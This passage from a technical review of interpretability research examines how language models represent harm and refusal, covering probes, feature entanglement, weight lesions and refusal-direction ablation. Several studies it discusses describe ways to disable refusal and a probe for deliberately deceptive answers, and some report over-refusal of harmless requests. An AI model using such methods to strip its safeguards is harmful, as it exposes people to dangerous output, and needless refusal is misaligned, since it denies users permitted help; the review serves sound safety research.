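| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 1.39 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| Chats | 0.04 | −0.58 | −0.21 | 0.04 |

Fine-tuning on correct labels greatly improved the answers for three kinds of text, including newspaper segments written by a different AI. Random labels and topic labels did not help, so practice at answering does not explain the improvement. Probes detected little change in how the model represented the texts. They transferred between the base model and the fine-tuned copies with a loss of at most 0.02 in d′, apart from one loss of 0.15. However, many of these probes scored near their maximum and could have missed small changes.

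The most interesting evidence comes from the chats, where training on correct labels made the answers worse than chance. Laubrock had trained a probe on news texts in the base model, before any fine-tuning. Across the 300 chats, the probe's scores had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the answers of the copies trained on correct labels, and of 0.04 with the answers of the copies trained on random labels. The first correlation was still 0.63 after he controlled for a classifier based on words and word pairs. Training on correct labels thus seems to have connected the answer to a distinction that the base model already represented for news, and the copies then applied that distinction to chats, where it led to wrong answers.

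A safety team could cause the same problem by repairing a model's readout with labeled requests about weapons. The model may start to use a cue that separates harmful from harmless requests about weapons but works backwards for medicine, so the team should test the repair on topics that were not in the training data. The experiment does not explain the original decline, though, because fine-tuning on the 20,000 conversations alone did not reproduce it.

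### A value that the model has but does not report

A model can also represent something that the prompt states outright and fail to use it. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) gave models prompts in which one key had the value "apple" and, after some filler, a second key had the value "banana". After more filler, the prompt asked for the first key's value. When the models failed, they usually gave another of the possible values.

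Karim and colleagues trained a probe on the final-layer states from these errors alone. In a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, it identified the correct value 74% of the time, compared with about 2% by chance. Testing only the errors is a good safeguard, because a probe's overall accuracy may come mostly from cases that the model also gets right. But the question in their template is about the first key, so the probe may have detected which value came first rather than which value answered the question. Asking about the second key in half of the prompts would distinguish these two explanations.

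They also defined a measure of how much information goes unused. If V is the correct value, H the internal state and Y the model's answer, then

routing efficiency = I(V; Y) / I(V; H)

Efficiency is the information in the answer divided by the information available in the state. An efficiency near zero means that the answer uses almost none of the available information. But mutual information does not depend on whether the answer is right. A model that called every true statement false and every false one true would have an efficiency of 1, because reversing its answers would recover the truth. A researcher therefore also needs d′, which would be strongly negative for this model.

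Repeating the correct value every 128 tokens raised the Qwen model's score from 0 to 399 out of 400 with 1,024-token stretches of filler. This is a practical remedy, but it does not show that the original representation was intact, because the repetition gave the model new copies of the information.

### Features that a probe uses and features that drive the answer

Even when a probe succeeds for the right reasons, the model may base its answer on other features. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe for the truth of factual statements in a Gemma model instructed to answer deceptively. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that breaks an internal state down into a few active features from a long list. Theirs had 16,384 features.

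They ranked these features in two ways, by how closely each one's direction matched the probe's and by how strongly a small change in the feature would affect the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 on both lists. That is far more than the 0.6 expected by chance, but most of the probe's top features were not among those that most affected the answer.

Tiwari and colleagues then ablated sets of features. Removing 16 features that were on both lists changed 13% of the answers, and removing 54 changed 27%. Removing equal numbers of features that only the probe ranked highly changed about 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. The probe's output changed most when they removed the features that only the probe ranked highly.

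Selection explains part of the contrast, since removing features chosen for their influence on the answer should change more answers. The contrast also shrank, to 12% against 8.5%, when the researchers chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other. The useful finding is that a probe's weights are a poor guide to what the model uses.

These changes are also weak evidence about discrimination. In a test on 800 statements, removing 16 shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only four from "False" to "True", and the answers became no more accurate. A shift in the criterion would produce this pattern. The shared features clearly affect the answer, but only a drop in d′ after their removal would show that they help the model tell true from false.

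Adding a direction can also give misleading results. In the larger Gemma model, Laubrock pushed states at the answer position toward those of AI chats, and the model became more inclined to answer "human". He notes that this apparent reversal of the readout largely restates the original result, because the model computes its answer from those same states and already scored AI chats as more human. Steering an earlier state would be a more independent test.

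### What would establish an unread representation

The first requirement is a probe that works on new topics and wordings, on the prompts where the model fails, and on examples in which the property no longer coincides with other cues. Laubrock's probes generalized to new newspaper texts but not from newspapers to chats, so they support a claim only about newspaper texts.

Second, removing the feature should not change the answer. Most other faults would also produce this null result in a model at the floor, so it counts as evidence only if the feature can also be decoded. The researcher also needs to show that the removal worked. A new probe should no longer detect the feature, and the same removal should impair a task that does use it, such as saying whether a violent request concerns a video game or real life. If accuracy on that task falls sharply while refusals stay the same, the refusals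 probably do not depend on the feature. If the model uses the feature in reverse, removing it should raise d′ from below zero to about zero.

Finally, a researcher should be able to repair the readout without changing the representation. With an open model, they can freeze every layer up to the one where the probe succeeds, then train only the later layers on pairs of similar requests. The frozen layers will produce the same states, so any improvement must come from the readout. The later layers might still learn the distinction from other information in those states, much as a powerful probe can. The researcher should therefore train a second copy on an arbitrary distinction, as in a control task for probes. If the real distinction takes 50 pairs to learn and the arbitrary one takes 5,000, the frozen states probably already represented the real one in an easily usable form.

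## Is the feature entangled with something else?

A model can represent the difference between harmful and harmless requests, use it in its answers, and still fail because the state that tracks harm also tracks another property. For example, the danger score rose equally for harmful intent and for violent wording.

Researchers call two features entangled for at least three reasons. The features may occur together in the training data, their directions in the model's internal states may overlap, or the model may compute them with the same weights. Removing or steering one feature has different effects in each case.

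### Shared data, directions and weights

Suppose most harmful requests in a model's safety training data contain violent words and most harmless ones don't. The model may represent intent and wording separately and still learn to refuse because of either. A harm direction computed from requests with the same correlation will mix the two, and removing it will weaken the model's response to both. If intent and wording vary independently in the researcher's examples, the direction can capture intent alone, and removing it should leave the response to wording intact.

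Some overlap between directions is unavoidable under superposition, because a model with more features than dimensions cannot keep them all at right angles. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes small networks trained to store five features in two dimensions. When every feature was always active, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Neighboring directions in a regular pentagon have a cosine of 0.31, so a feature at full strength looks like its neighbor at about a third of full strength. The network can tolerate this interference because rare features seldom occur together. Interference can be much smaller in a space with thousands of dimensions, which has room for a vast number of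 nearly perpendicular directions.

Correlations in the data can make feature directions overlap more than lack of space requires. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) notes that some features share dimensions because of structure in the data. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to compress lists of words that occur together in Wikipedia passages. Words with related meanings ended up in similar directions, and "December" helped the network reconstruct "Christmas". The clusters were clear with 200 dimensions for 10,000 words and weaker with 800, but they returned when training penalized large weights. The network was far simpler than a language model, but a language model might save capacity in the same way if violent words and harmful intent usually occur together.

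The overlap between two features determines how much an intervention on one affects the other. Let u and v be unit vectors for harm and violent wording, with cosine ρ between them, and let the state be x = hu + wv, where h and w are the strengths of the two features. Removing the component of x along u leaves w(v − ρu), so a readout along v keeps 1 − ρ² of the wording signal. Steering by adding αu raises the same readout by αρ. If ρ is 0.1, removal reduces the wording signal by 1%, while steering changes the readout by 10% of the amount added. If ρ is 0.8, the figures are 64% and 80%. A small overlap is therefore easier to detect by steering than by removal.

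Partial overlap does not necessarily prevent discrimination. A linear readout can avoid interference from v by using just the part of u that is perpendicular to v, which keeps √(1 − ρ²) of the harm signal, or 60% if ρ is 0.8. A linear readout cannot separate the two features only if ρ is 1 or −1, or if the remaining signal is too weak to detect over the noise.

Two features can also depend on the same weights even when their directions are perpendicular. For example, one attention head may copy information about both intent and wording from the request to the position where the reply begins, and write each in its own direction.

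| What the features share | Removing one feature's direction | Steering along it | Removing or retraining the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only training examples | Spares the other, if the direction comes from balanced examples | Spares the other, on the same condition | Can spare the other |
| Directions | Weakens the other | Changes the other | Can affect both |
| Weights | Spares the other | Spares the other | Affects both |

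### Why joint impairment is weak evidence of sharing

A lesion that impairs two abilities does not prove that they share a mechanism. In Gerstmann's syndrome, for example, patients confuse left and right, cannot identify fingers, and have trouble with arithmetic and writing. According to *Gerstmann’s Syndrome and Limb Apraxia*, these four deficits may occur together by coincidence, or only because the networks behind them lie close to one another.

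Strokes systematically create such combinations. *The impact of etiology in lesion-symptom mapping* gives the example of two regions supplied by the same artery. A stroke in that artery will probably damage both, so a region that contributes nothing to an ability can seem responsible for its loss. In *Human brain lesion-deficit inference remapped*, Mah, Husain and colleagues (2014) found that the established method, which tests each small volume of the brain separately, puts functions in the wrong place for this reason. They recommended analyzing the whole pattern of damage at once. *Lesion mapping in neuropsychological research* points out that even this cannot help if two regions are never damaged separately.

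A coarse lesion in a language model has the same effect. Removing an entire attention layer may remove one head that detects harmful intent and another that tracks who is speaking, although neither depends on the other. But a researcher can then remove each head alone, whereas nobody can choose which parts of the brain a stroke damages. Two abilities can also fail together because one uses the output of the other, or because the lesion leaves the model unable to write coherent text.

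### Trade-off curves

A better test is to increase the severity of a lesion in steps and plot the loss of one ability against the loss of another. If the mechanism for harm discrimination is separable, some lesion should remove it with little effect on other abilities. Those abilities should instead decline in proportion to harm discrimination if the mechanism is entangled with them. In this invented example, the other ability is answering exam questions with four options, so chance accuracy is 25%.

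| Harm discrimination (d′) | Exam score if separable | Exam score if entangled |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 80% | 80% |
| 1.0 | 80% | 53% |
| 0 | 79% | 25% |

A clean lesion is stronger evidence than a proportionate loss. One clean lesion is enough to show that the model can lose the first ability without the second, although the researcher should confirm the result on new questions and check that backup components are not hiding damage to the second ability. A proportionate loss may only mean that every lesion so far was too coarse, and the shape of the curve also depends on how difficult each task is, as with any resource artifact. A finding of entanglement is therefore only as reliable as the search for a more precise lesion. Studies that prune weights to suppress harmful output rely on the same comparison.

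Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for such a trade-off in the weights of five open Llama and Qwen models. They calculated how safety training had changed each model's weights and identified the main directions of that change. They then trained the models on a mixture of 80% mathematics problems and 20% harmful answers, and removed a growing part of the resulting weight changes along the safety directions. Harmfulness and mathematics scores fell together. If the directions had been specific to safety, harmfulness should have fallen while the gains in mathematics remained. Removing the safety directions reduced mathematics scores more sharply than removing random directions did, and reduced harmfulness at a similar rate.

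This is good evidence that these directions affect learning in general. Ponkshe and colleagues also conclude that harmful and useful prompts lack distinct representations, since both kinds of prompt produce states that vary along largely the same directions. This conclusion is less well supported, because two sets of points can vary along the same hundred directions and still lie far apart along one of them. That is why a single direction can control refusal even though the prompts overlap in most other respects.

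### A medical failure that steering did not correct

In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, Liu (2026) attributes a failure in medical reasoning to entanglement. Llama 3.1 8B answered each of 10,178 exam questions ten times. When at least six of the ten answers were correct, Liu classified the long wrong ones as "overthinking". The other wrong answers came from false medical facts or faulty logic. A probe on the model's state at the end of an answer distinguished overthinking from the other failures with 71.6% accuracy, compared with 66.7% for always choosing the more common class.

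Liu's main measure of entanglement is the *specificity ratio*. For each kind of failure, Liu subtracted the average state of the wrong answers from the average state of correct ones and scaled the result to length one. This gives three vectors, v₁, v₂ and v₃, with an average of v̄. The ratio is the share of a vector that remains after removing its component along v̄:

specificity = ‖v₁ − proj(v₁)‖² / ‖v₁‖² = 1 − cos²(v₁, v̄)

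Here proj(v₁) is the component of v₁ along v̄, the average of the failure vectors. The result was 0.119, so about 88% of v₁ lay along v̄.

That number is less informative than it looks, because v̄ includes v₁. If each pair of vectors has the same cosine c, then cos²(v₁, v̄) is (1 + 2c)/3 and the ratio is 2(1 − c)/3. Three unrelated directions would therefore give a ratio of 0.67, not 1. The average cosine between Liu's vectors was 0.820, which gives 0.12, so the ratio mostly reflects how similar the three vectors are. They may be similar only because each one contrasts wrong answers with correct ones, so the ratio cannot show that the model uses the shared part for medical reasoning.

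The comparison with refusal has a related problem, because the average did not include the refusal direction. That direction, which Liu used successfully for steering, scored 0.999. When Liu included it in the average, refusal's score fell to 0.851 and overthinking's rose from 0.119 to 0.335, so refusal is still more distinct, but by much less.

Erasing the direction is a more direct test. Removing the overthinking direction at layer 16 lowered accuracy on 1,273 new questions by 3.6 percentage points (p = 0.01), correcting 131 wrong answers and making 177 correct ones wrong. On a subset of 300 questions, removing ten random directions changed accuracy by an average of +0.3 points. The direction evidently matters for correct answers, although a random direction in a space of 4,096 dimensions usually carries very little of the state's variation, so it is a weak control. Liu also acknowledges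 that correct reasoning may require this direction itself. In that case, there would be no separate error signal to disentangle from the model's medical reasoning.

None of 29 ways of steering with fixed directions reliably improved accuracy, and steering along the shared direction lowered it by 12.1 points. The probe's confidence on a question did not correlate with the effect of steering (r = −0.002, p = 0.97). But if steering changes answers haphazardly, that correlation will be near zero whether the feature is entangled, unread or a by-product of the failure.

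Timing supports the by-product explanation. Before the model began to answer, a probe detected overthinking with only 54.4% balanced accuracy (chance is 50%). The signal arises as the model reasons, so the probe may be detecting the result of an error rather than its cause. However, a small nonlinear network that adjusted the states raised accuracy by 2.8 points (p = 0.025), which suggests that any entanglement is partial.

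### Stock refusals in the training data

Training examples can tie refusal to superficial features of a request. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, divided each refusal in a safety dataset into two parts, a stock statement such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request" and an explanation of what is wrong with the request. They trained copies of four base models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples, varying only the form of the refusals. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B then complied with harmful requests from AdvBench and with harmless ones that sound alarming from XSTest and OKTest.

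| Form of the refusals in training | AdvBench (harmful) | XSTest (harmless) | OKTest (harmless) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock statement, then explanation | 2% | 39% | 41% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then explanation | 2% | 44% | 46% |
| One of 15 varied statements, then explanation | 2% | 55% | 55% |
| Explanation only | 2% | 71% | 60% |
| Explanation that names the requested action | 4% | 80% | 72% |

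The polite opening did almost as much harm as the stock refusal, although it has nothing to do with refusing. A likely reason is that any fixed opening marks the safety examples as a group. The model has to produce its first words before it has explained anything, and words such as "kill" are an easy cue for when to use that opening.

Kim and Kim say that stock statements prevent models from telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Their figures support this better for Llama than for Mistral. If refusals on AdvBench count as hits and refusals on XSTest count as false alarms, removing the statement raises Llama's d′ from about 1.8 to 2.6. Mistral's d′ rises only from 2.3 to 2.4, while its criterion moves from about −1.2 to −0.5, which means that it mainly became less ready to refuse.

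The association can be specific to a single word. In a further experiment, Kim and Kim added the stock statement only to refusals of requests that contained one chosen word: "drug", "kill", "money", "steal" or "shoot". They then tested each of the five resulting models on 50 harmless requests per word. For every word, the model with the statement attached to that word complied least often, which would happen by chance about once in 3,125 times. With "shoot", compliance was 72%, against 88% to 90% in the other four models. The effect also spread in one case, as compliance with harmless "money" requests fell from 60% to 42% even when the statement was attached to a different word.

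These results show that harm and wording are entangled in the training data and in behavior, but they don't establish that the model's internal states mix the two. The same difference appeared without retraining. Kim and Kim put a few example conversations in the prompt of the original Llama model. When the example refusals contained stock statements, the model complied with 52% of the harmless XSTest requests and 4% of the harmful AdvBench requests. When they contained only explanations, it complied with 81% and 6%. The weights were the same in both cases, so they must have been able to support the better discrimination. The stock statements probably changed which information the answer depended on, which would make this partly a readout fault.

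### Claims to have a mind

Developers often train models not to claim consciousness. In *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs*, Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) asked whether this training also weakens *theory of mind*, the ability to work out what others believe and want. In people, the two are thought to be related. They removed the refusal direction from three small Llama and Gemma models, using Arditi and colleagues' method, and then gave the models questionnaires and reasoning tests.

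| Measure | Change after removing the direction | p |
|---|---|---|
| Own consciousness (0 to 10) | +2.10 | below 0.001 |
| Own sentience (0 to 10) | +1.82 | below 0.001 |
| MoToMQA, theory of mind (% correct) | +2.4 | 0.49 |
| HI-ToM, theory of mind (% correct) | −4.2 | 0.06 |
| SimpleToM, theory of mind (% correct) | +0.8 | 0.75 |

Removing the direction restored the models' claims to have a mind but did not improve their theory of mind. Refusing harmful requests and denying consciousness seem to depend on a common direction that theory of mind does not require. However, the nonsignificant change on HI-ToM does not prove that theory of mind was unaffected, because the p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from a loss of about 8.6 points to a gain of 0.2.

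If a shift in the criterion makes a model more likely to agree, its ratings rise, but its accuracy on a balanced test may not change. After the ablation, the models also gave higher ratings to the minds of robots, oceans and animals, and expressed more belief in God. Asking them to rate something unrelated to minds, such as how durable a robot is, would show whether they had become more likely to agree in general.

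Kim and colleagues used such questions to study directions in Llama. At the last layer, the angle between the directions for refusing and for attributing minds grew from 97 degrees in the base model to 122 degrees after post-training, so the two became more opposed. Averaged over all layers, their cosine fell by 0.167, while the cosine between refusal and theory of mind hardly changed. A control direction for physical properties of the same robots and animals showed no significant shift either. Post-training therefore seems to have created much of the overlap between refusing and denying minds.

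The study describes this overlap as an unintended effect of training against malicious use, because almost none of the 260 harmful prompts used to find the refusal direction concerned the model's own mind. But the researchers' prompts don't show what was in the developers' training data, which may well have included examples of a model denying that it is conscious.

### The best direction for reading may not be the best for steering

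All of these tests depend on choosing a direction, and the direction that best detects a feature is often different from the one that best changes it. The usual steering direction is the *mean difference* Δμ, the average state with the feature minus the average state without it. If the states in both groups are normally distributed with the same covariance Σ, the best linear probe is instead proportional to Σ⁻¹Δμ. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to noisy directions and means that some parts of the state are used only to cancel noise in others.

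Suppose a state consists of two numbers. The first is higher by 3 when a request is harmful. Longer requests raise both numbers equally, which adds variation with a standard deviation of 2, and each number also has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. The first number alone separates harmful from harmless requests with a d′ of 1.3. The best probe computes five times the first number minus four times the second and reaches 2.2, because the subtraction cancels most of the effect of length. Steering along the probe's direction would also change the second number, which harmfulness does not affect, and could disturb whatever the model uses that number for.

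Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a series of directions between these two extremes in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. For a fair comparison, they adjusted the steering strength until each direction had the same side effect on neutral sentences. The best direction for steering was closer to the mean difference than the best direction for probing in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The best probe direction had only 21% to 64% of the mean difference's steering effect for truthfulness, but it steered about as well for sentiment.

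The layer where a probe works best can also differ from the layer where steering works best. Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, studied emotion in three models that process text, sound and images. In one model, a probe worked best at the last layer, but adding a direction for joy there had no more effect than adding a random one. Adding joy directions at four earlier layers had about 26 times the effect, but this overstates the importance of location because it compares four layers with one. At the single earlier layer they tested, the effect was about seven times as large as at the last layer, and its confidence interval just included zero.

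A failure to steer along a probe's direction is therefore weak evidence of entanglement. In the two-number example, any side effects would come from the probe's use of length, not from a link between length and harm in the model. Erasing the probe's direction would also leave some information about harm, which another probe could detect with a d′ of about 0.6. Erasing the mean difference would remove all of that information, but the mean difference includes everything that differs on average between the two sets of examples. If the harmful examples are also more violent, it will make separate features look entangled. This choice also affected Liu's results, in which the directions from probes were five to six times as specific as the mean differences.

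Researchers can avoid much of this ambiguity by using equal numbers of four kinds of request: harmful and violent, harmful and mild, harmless and violent, and harmless and mild. Subtracting the average state for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones gives a direction for harm and largely cancels the effects of wording. Subtracting the average for mild requests from the average for violent ones gives a direction for wording. If the two directions are nearly identical, as in the example of the danger score, the overlap is in the model and new training data is the most likely remedy. If they are nearly perpendicular but pruning always impairs both responses, shared weights are a better explanation. Researchers should still draw trade-off curves for several directions and layers, because removing the feature along the first direction tried may have side effects that another direction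 would avoid.

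## What do ablation studies of harm recognition and refusal show?

Two studies of how open language models handle harmful requests conclude that a model's recognition of harm can differ from its response. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, removed tiny sets of weights and reported a double dissociation between producing harmful content and refusing to produce it. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, steered internal states and found one direction that changed the models' judgment of harm and another that mainly made them refuse.

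### Four abilities and a very small lesion

In a study first released in April 2026, Orgad and colleagues distinguished four things a model can do with a harmful request. It can produce the harmful content, refuse, explain why the request is harmful, or detect the harm by answering a yes-or-no question. Their main experiments used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B and 32B, all trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

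To find the weights that support production, they took 412 harmful requests and the responses each model gave while its refusals were disabled. They then scored every weight W:

I = W × ∂L/∂W

L is the loss, which falls as the model gives the harmful response a higher probability, and ∂L/∂W is the rate at which the loss changes with the weight. Setting the weight to zero changes the loss by approximately −I. For example, a weight of 0.5 with a rate of −0.2 has a score I of 0.5 × (−0.2) = −0.1. Removing it would raise the loss by about 0.1 and make the harmful response less likely, so this weight supports the response.

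They also scored the weights on 412 ordinary instructions, ignoring the sign, and dropped from the harm list any weight that ranked high for those instructions. The remaining weights made up about 0.0005% to 0.001% of each model. In a model with 8 billion weights, 0.001% is 80,000 weights.

The table shows the effects of this production lesion and of a similarly small lesion that targeted refusal. A classifier scored production from 0 to 1 by how specific and useful the harmful response was, and another language model graded the explanations from 1 to 5.

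| | Production | Harmful requests refused | Harmful requests judged harmful | Harmless requests judged harmful | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, intact | 0.55 | 85% | 99% | 2% | 4.6 |
| Llama, production lesion | 0.04 | 99% | 100% | 32% | 4.2 |
| Llama, refusal lesion | 0.73 | 6% | 99% | 39% | 3.0 |
| Qwen 14B, intact | 0.17 | 100% | 99% | 0% | 5.0 |
| Qwen 14B, production lesion | 0.00 | 100% | 90% | 8% | 3.9 |
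| Qwen 14B, refusal lesion | 0.78 | 4% | 63% | 0% | 3.7 |

The production lesion also worked across kinds of harm. When Orgad and colleagues chose the weights using only requests about malware, the lesion also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm, even though they had excluded requests that fell into both the training and test categories. The weights chosen for different kinds of harm overlapped substantially, which is stronger evidence of a shared component than joint impairment alone.

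### Refusal as a fallback

After the production lesion, the models refused even to discuss harm. Qwen answered every detection question before the lesion but refused 91% of them afterwards, and its rate of refusing to explain rose from 1% to 99%. Taken at face value, these figures would suggest that the lesion destroyed the model's understanding of harm.

Orgad and colleagues therefore recorded the refusal rates first and then repeated the tests with refusals bypassed. The table's production, detection and explanation scores for the intact and production-lesioned models come from these repeated tests. The researchers conclude that detection and explanation remained largely intact. For explanation, this conclusion is fair for Llama, but Qwen's grade fell more than a quarter of the way to the bottom of the scale.

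Detection is harder to assess. After the lesion, Llama still recognized a reported 100% of harmful requests, but it also called 32% of harmless ones harmful, up from 2%. Its d′ was about 4.4 before the lesion. If d′ had not changed, a false-alarm rate of 32% would go with a hit rate of 99.995%, which also rounds to 100%. Because the requests were so easy to classify, these results cannot show whether the lesion moved only the criterion or also lowered sensitivity. Qwen's hit rate fell to 90%, but almost all of its misses were responses that contained neither "yes" nor "no".

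A lesion aimed at detection raises the same doubt. When asked whether requests were harmful, the lesioned Qwen answered "no" for 99% of harmful requests and all harmless ones, but it still refused 81% of harmful requests. It may have lost the ability to detect harm when asked, or it may have stopped answering "yes". Qwen's average on general reasoning tests, some of which use yes-or-no questions, also fell from 66% to 51%. Asking it questions unrelated to harm whose correct answer is "yes" would help distinguish the two explanations. In Llama, no lesion removed detection without also damaging factual recall and the coherence of its text.

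### What the controls rule out

Orgad and colleagues removed random weights, matched in number and size within each part of the model, and found almost no effect on harmful production or anything else. This shows that the choice of weights matters, but not that the lesion is selective, because a random lesion that does no damage cannot show which abilities fail first when a model is damaged.

A more informative control removed the weights ranked just below the chosen ones. This also reduced harmful production, but by less, and the difference was larger in the two Qwen models. In Llama, removing the lower-ranked weights also damaged instruction following more than removing the chosen ones did. Removing the top-ranked weights therefore gave a better trade-off between reducing harmful production and keeping other abilities.

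Orgad and colleagues also targeted factual knowledge, to check whether their method would isolate any ability it was aimed at. As the models lost the ability to answer quiz questions, harmful production declined roughly in proportion, so the method does not always produce a clean separation. Some asymmetry is to be expected, though, because a model needs facts to give useful harmful instructions but does not need to be willing to give them to answer a quiz. The comparison was also uneven, because the researchers protected weights that mattered for ordinary tasks when they removed harmful production, but did not protect weights that mattered for harmful production when they removed factual knowledge.

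Finally, Orgad and colleagues retrained the lesioned models on a small set of harmful examples. The models largely regained the ability to produce harmful content, which suggests that the lesion had not erased most of the underlying knowledge. The recovery was partial, because some responses looked like harmful instructions but had no usable content. The automated classifier often gave these nearly the same score as real instructions, so they used a second judge, which rated the lesioned models' responses as less useful.

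### How much of the sparing was built in

The lesion spared ordinary abilities partly by design, because it excluded weights that mattered for ordinary instructions. In Llama, the harm list contained the top 0.004% of weights. If the final lesion was at most about 0.001% of weights, the exclusion removed roughly three quarters of the list. The protected weights were only 0.07% of the model, so a list unrelated to them would have lost almost nothing. Most of the weights that matter most for harmful production in Llama therefore seem to matter for ordinary text too, and the lesion removed a separable remainder. This fits Orgad and colleagues' caution that they had found weights necessary for harmful production, not the whole mechanism.

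They also chose the size of the lesion using accuracy on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz. Among the settings that nearly eliminated harmful production on a set of validation requests, they took the one with the highest quiz accuracy. The small drop in Llama's quiz accuracy, from 68% to 64%, is therefore not surprising.

However, the exclusion cannot fully explain the clean separation. The protected instructions did not include safety-related ones, so the procedure did not protect detection or explanation. The same procedure also failed to produce a clean separation in several other models, so the exclusion does not guarantee one.

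Standard benchmarks can also miss damage to behavior closely related to the target. The production lesion was meant to remove harmful production, but it also raised Llama's refusal rate on harmless questions about personal finance from 2.3% to 70.1%. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model still answered most of these questions after the lesion but began to apologize in 73% of its responses.

### Is there a cross-over?

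The scores for production and refusal satisfy both DD1 and DD2 by a wide margin. In Llama, the model with the refusal lesion does better at production (0.73 against 0.04), and the model with the production lesion does better at refusal (99% against 6%). This makes the double dissociation a cross-over, and Qwen shows the same pattern.

A single process could still explain this cross-over. Orgad and colleagues scored production and refusal on the same requests, and a refusal scores close to zero for production. The whole pattern could therefore arise if the two lesions only changed how readily the model refuses, one increasing it and the other decreasing it.

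The better evidence comes from models with both kinds of damage. Even with refusal disabled, the production lesion reduced harmful production on the validation requests by 82% to 95% in the three models, while lowering quiz accuracy by no more than five points. The models did not explicitly refuse, and they often wrote incoherent text. Production must therefore depend on something besides readiness to refuse, because if only that readiness varied, a model with refusal disabled would have to produce harmful content.

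The size of this effect is less certain. On requests from a different collection, Llama's production score with refusal disabled fell only from 0.67 to 0.35. Llama's published samples also contain garbled fragments of refusals, so some tendency to refuse may have survived, while Qwen's samples repeat a single letter. The coherence of both models' quiz answers hardly changed, so neither model had lost its general ability to write.

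The claim that producing harmful content is separate from understanding it needs a different comparison, because production may be more fragile. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) examined questions that a model could answer both freely and by choosing from a list before it was pruned. After ordinary pruning, the model could still choose the answer but no longer produce it for 12% of these questions in English and for 34% to 39% in Swahili, Arabic and Russian. A lesion that impairs production but spares recognition could therefore be a resource artifact.

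A more useful cross-over in Orgad and colleagues' figures addresses this objection. Llama explains harm better after the production lesion than after the refusal lesion (4.2 against 3.0) but produces much less of it (0.04 against 0.73). These scores are not opposites by definition, and production being more fragile cannot explain why the refusal lesion impaired explanation more than the production lesion did. However, Llama with the refusal lesion often carried out the request instead of explaining it, which lowers its explanation score without showing that it understands less. In Qwen, the explanation scores differ by only 0.2 points.

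Orgad and colleagues also chose the refusal weights by a different rule, so the two lesions differed in more than location. An older method that removes about 2,600 times as many weights also disabled refusal, but it did far more damage to Qwen's understanding. Qwen then judged 18% of harmful requests and 12% of harmless ones to be harmful, a d′ of about 0.3, and called some requests harmful because of their spelling mistakes or high cost. With the smaller refusal lesion, its d′ was at least 2.9. Whether recognition survives the loss of refusal therefore depends heavily on how refusal is removed.

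The same difference in size weakens another contrast in the study. Refusal depended on a narrow band of layers, 11% to 16% of each model, while no comparably narrow band accounted for harmful production. But the refusal result came from the larger refusal lesion. If that lesion's weights are spread evenly across layers, the narrow band contains about 300 times as many weights as the entire production lesion.

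### Separation grows with safety training

Harmful production was more separable in some models than in others. The table shows the largest reduction Orgad and colleagues achieved without lowering quiz accuracy by more than ten points. OLMo 3 appears three times because its developer released checkpoints from successive stages of training.

| Model | Reduction when the model could still refuse | Reduction with refusal disabled |
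|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base model | 57% | not tested |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-trained | 95% | 97% |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-trained | 90% | 40% |
| OLMo 3 7B, after supervised fine-tuning | 82% | 39% |
| OLMo 3 7B, after preference training | 98% | 94% |
| OLMo 3 7B, after reinforcement learning | 99% | 96% |

Mistral had received no explicit safety training. The effect of its lesion shrank by more than half when the model could no longer refuse, so the lesion had mostly made it refuse more. The same was true of OLMo after supervised fine-tuning. The deeper separation appeared only after *preference training*, in which a model learns to favor the better of two responses.

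Orgad and colleagues infer that safety training reorganizes the weights responsible for generating harmful content. This is plausible, but the later OLMo checkpoints had also received more training of every kind. A controlled test would give two copies of a model the same amount of preference training, one with safety examples and one without.

If training creates the separation, a result from one model may not hold for another. In the Qwen family, Orgad and colleagues found no separation at 1.5 billion parameters, a separation with significant drawbacks at 7 billion, and the cleanest separation at 14 and 32 billion. This trend might continue in the much larger models companies now offer, but their safety training also differs from that of the models studied.

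Models with the same training data can also fail on different requests. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) reports a study that gave 150 one-billion-parameter models the same safety training. The models came from 75 pretraining runs, three for each of 25 collections of text. The researchers measured how often each model failed to refuse each of about 3,200 jailbreak prompts. Two models from the same pretraining run had nearly identical patterns of failure, with an average correlation of 0.984. The correlation was 0.811 for separate runs on the same text and 0.779 for runs on different text.

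The text accounted for more of the variance in the overall failure rate (49%) than the pretraining run did (32%). Chang and colleagues made no lesions, so their results do not show that internal organization varies to the same degree. But the results are a reason to repeat a diagnosis on several pretraining runs before attributing a fault to the training data.

### Steering harmfulness and refusal separately

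Zhao and colleagues compared the model's internal states at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, after the fixed markers that end the user's turn. They separately averaged the states for harmful requests that the model refused and harmless requests that it accepted, then checked which average was closer to the states for requests it got wrong.

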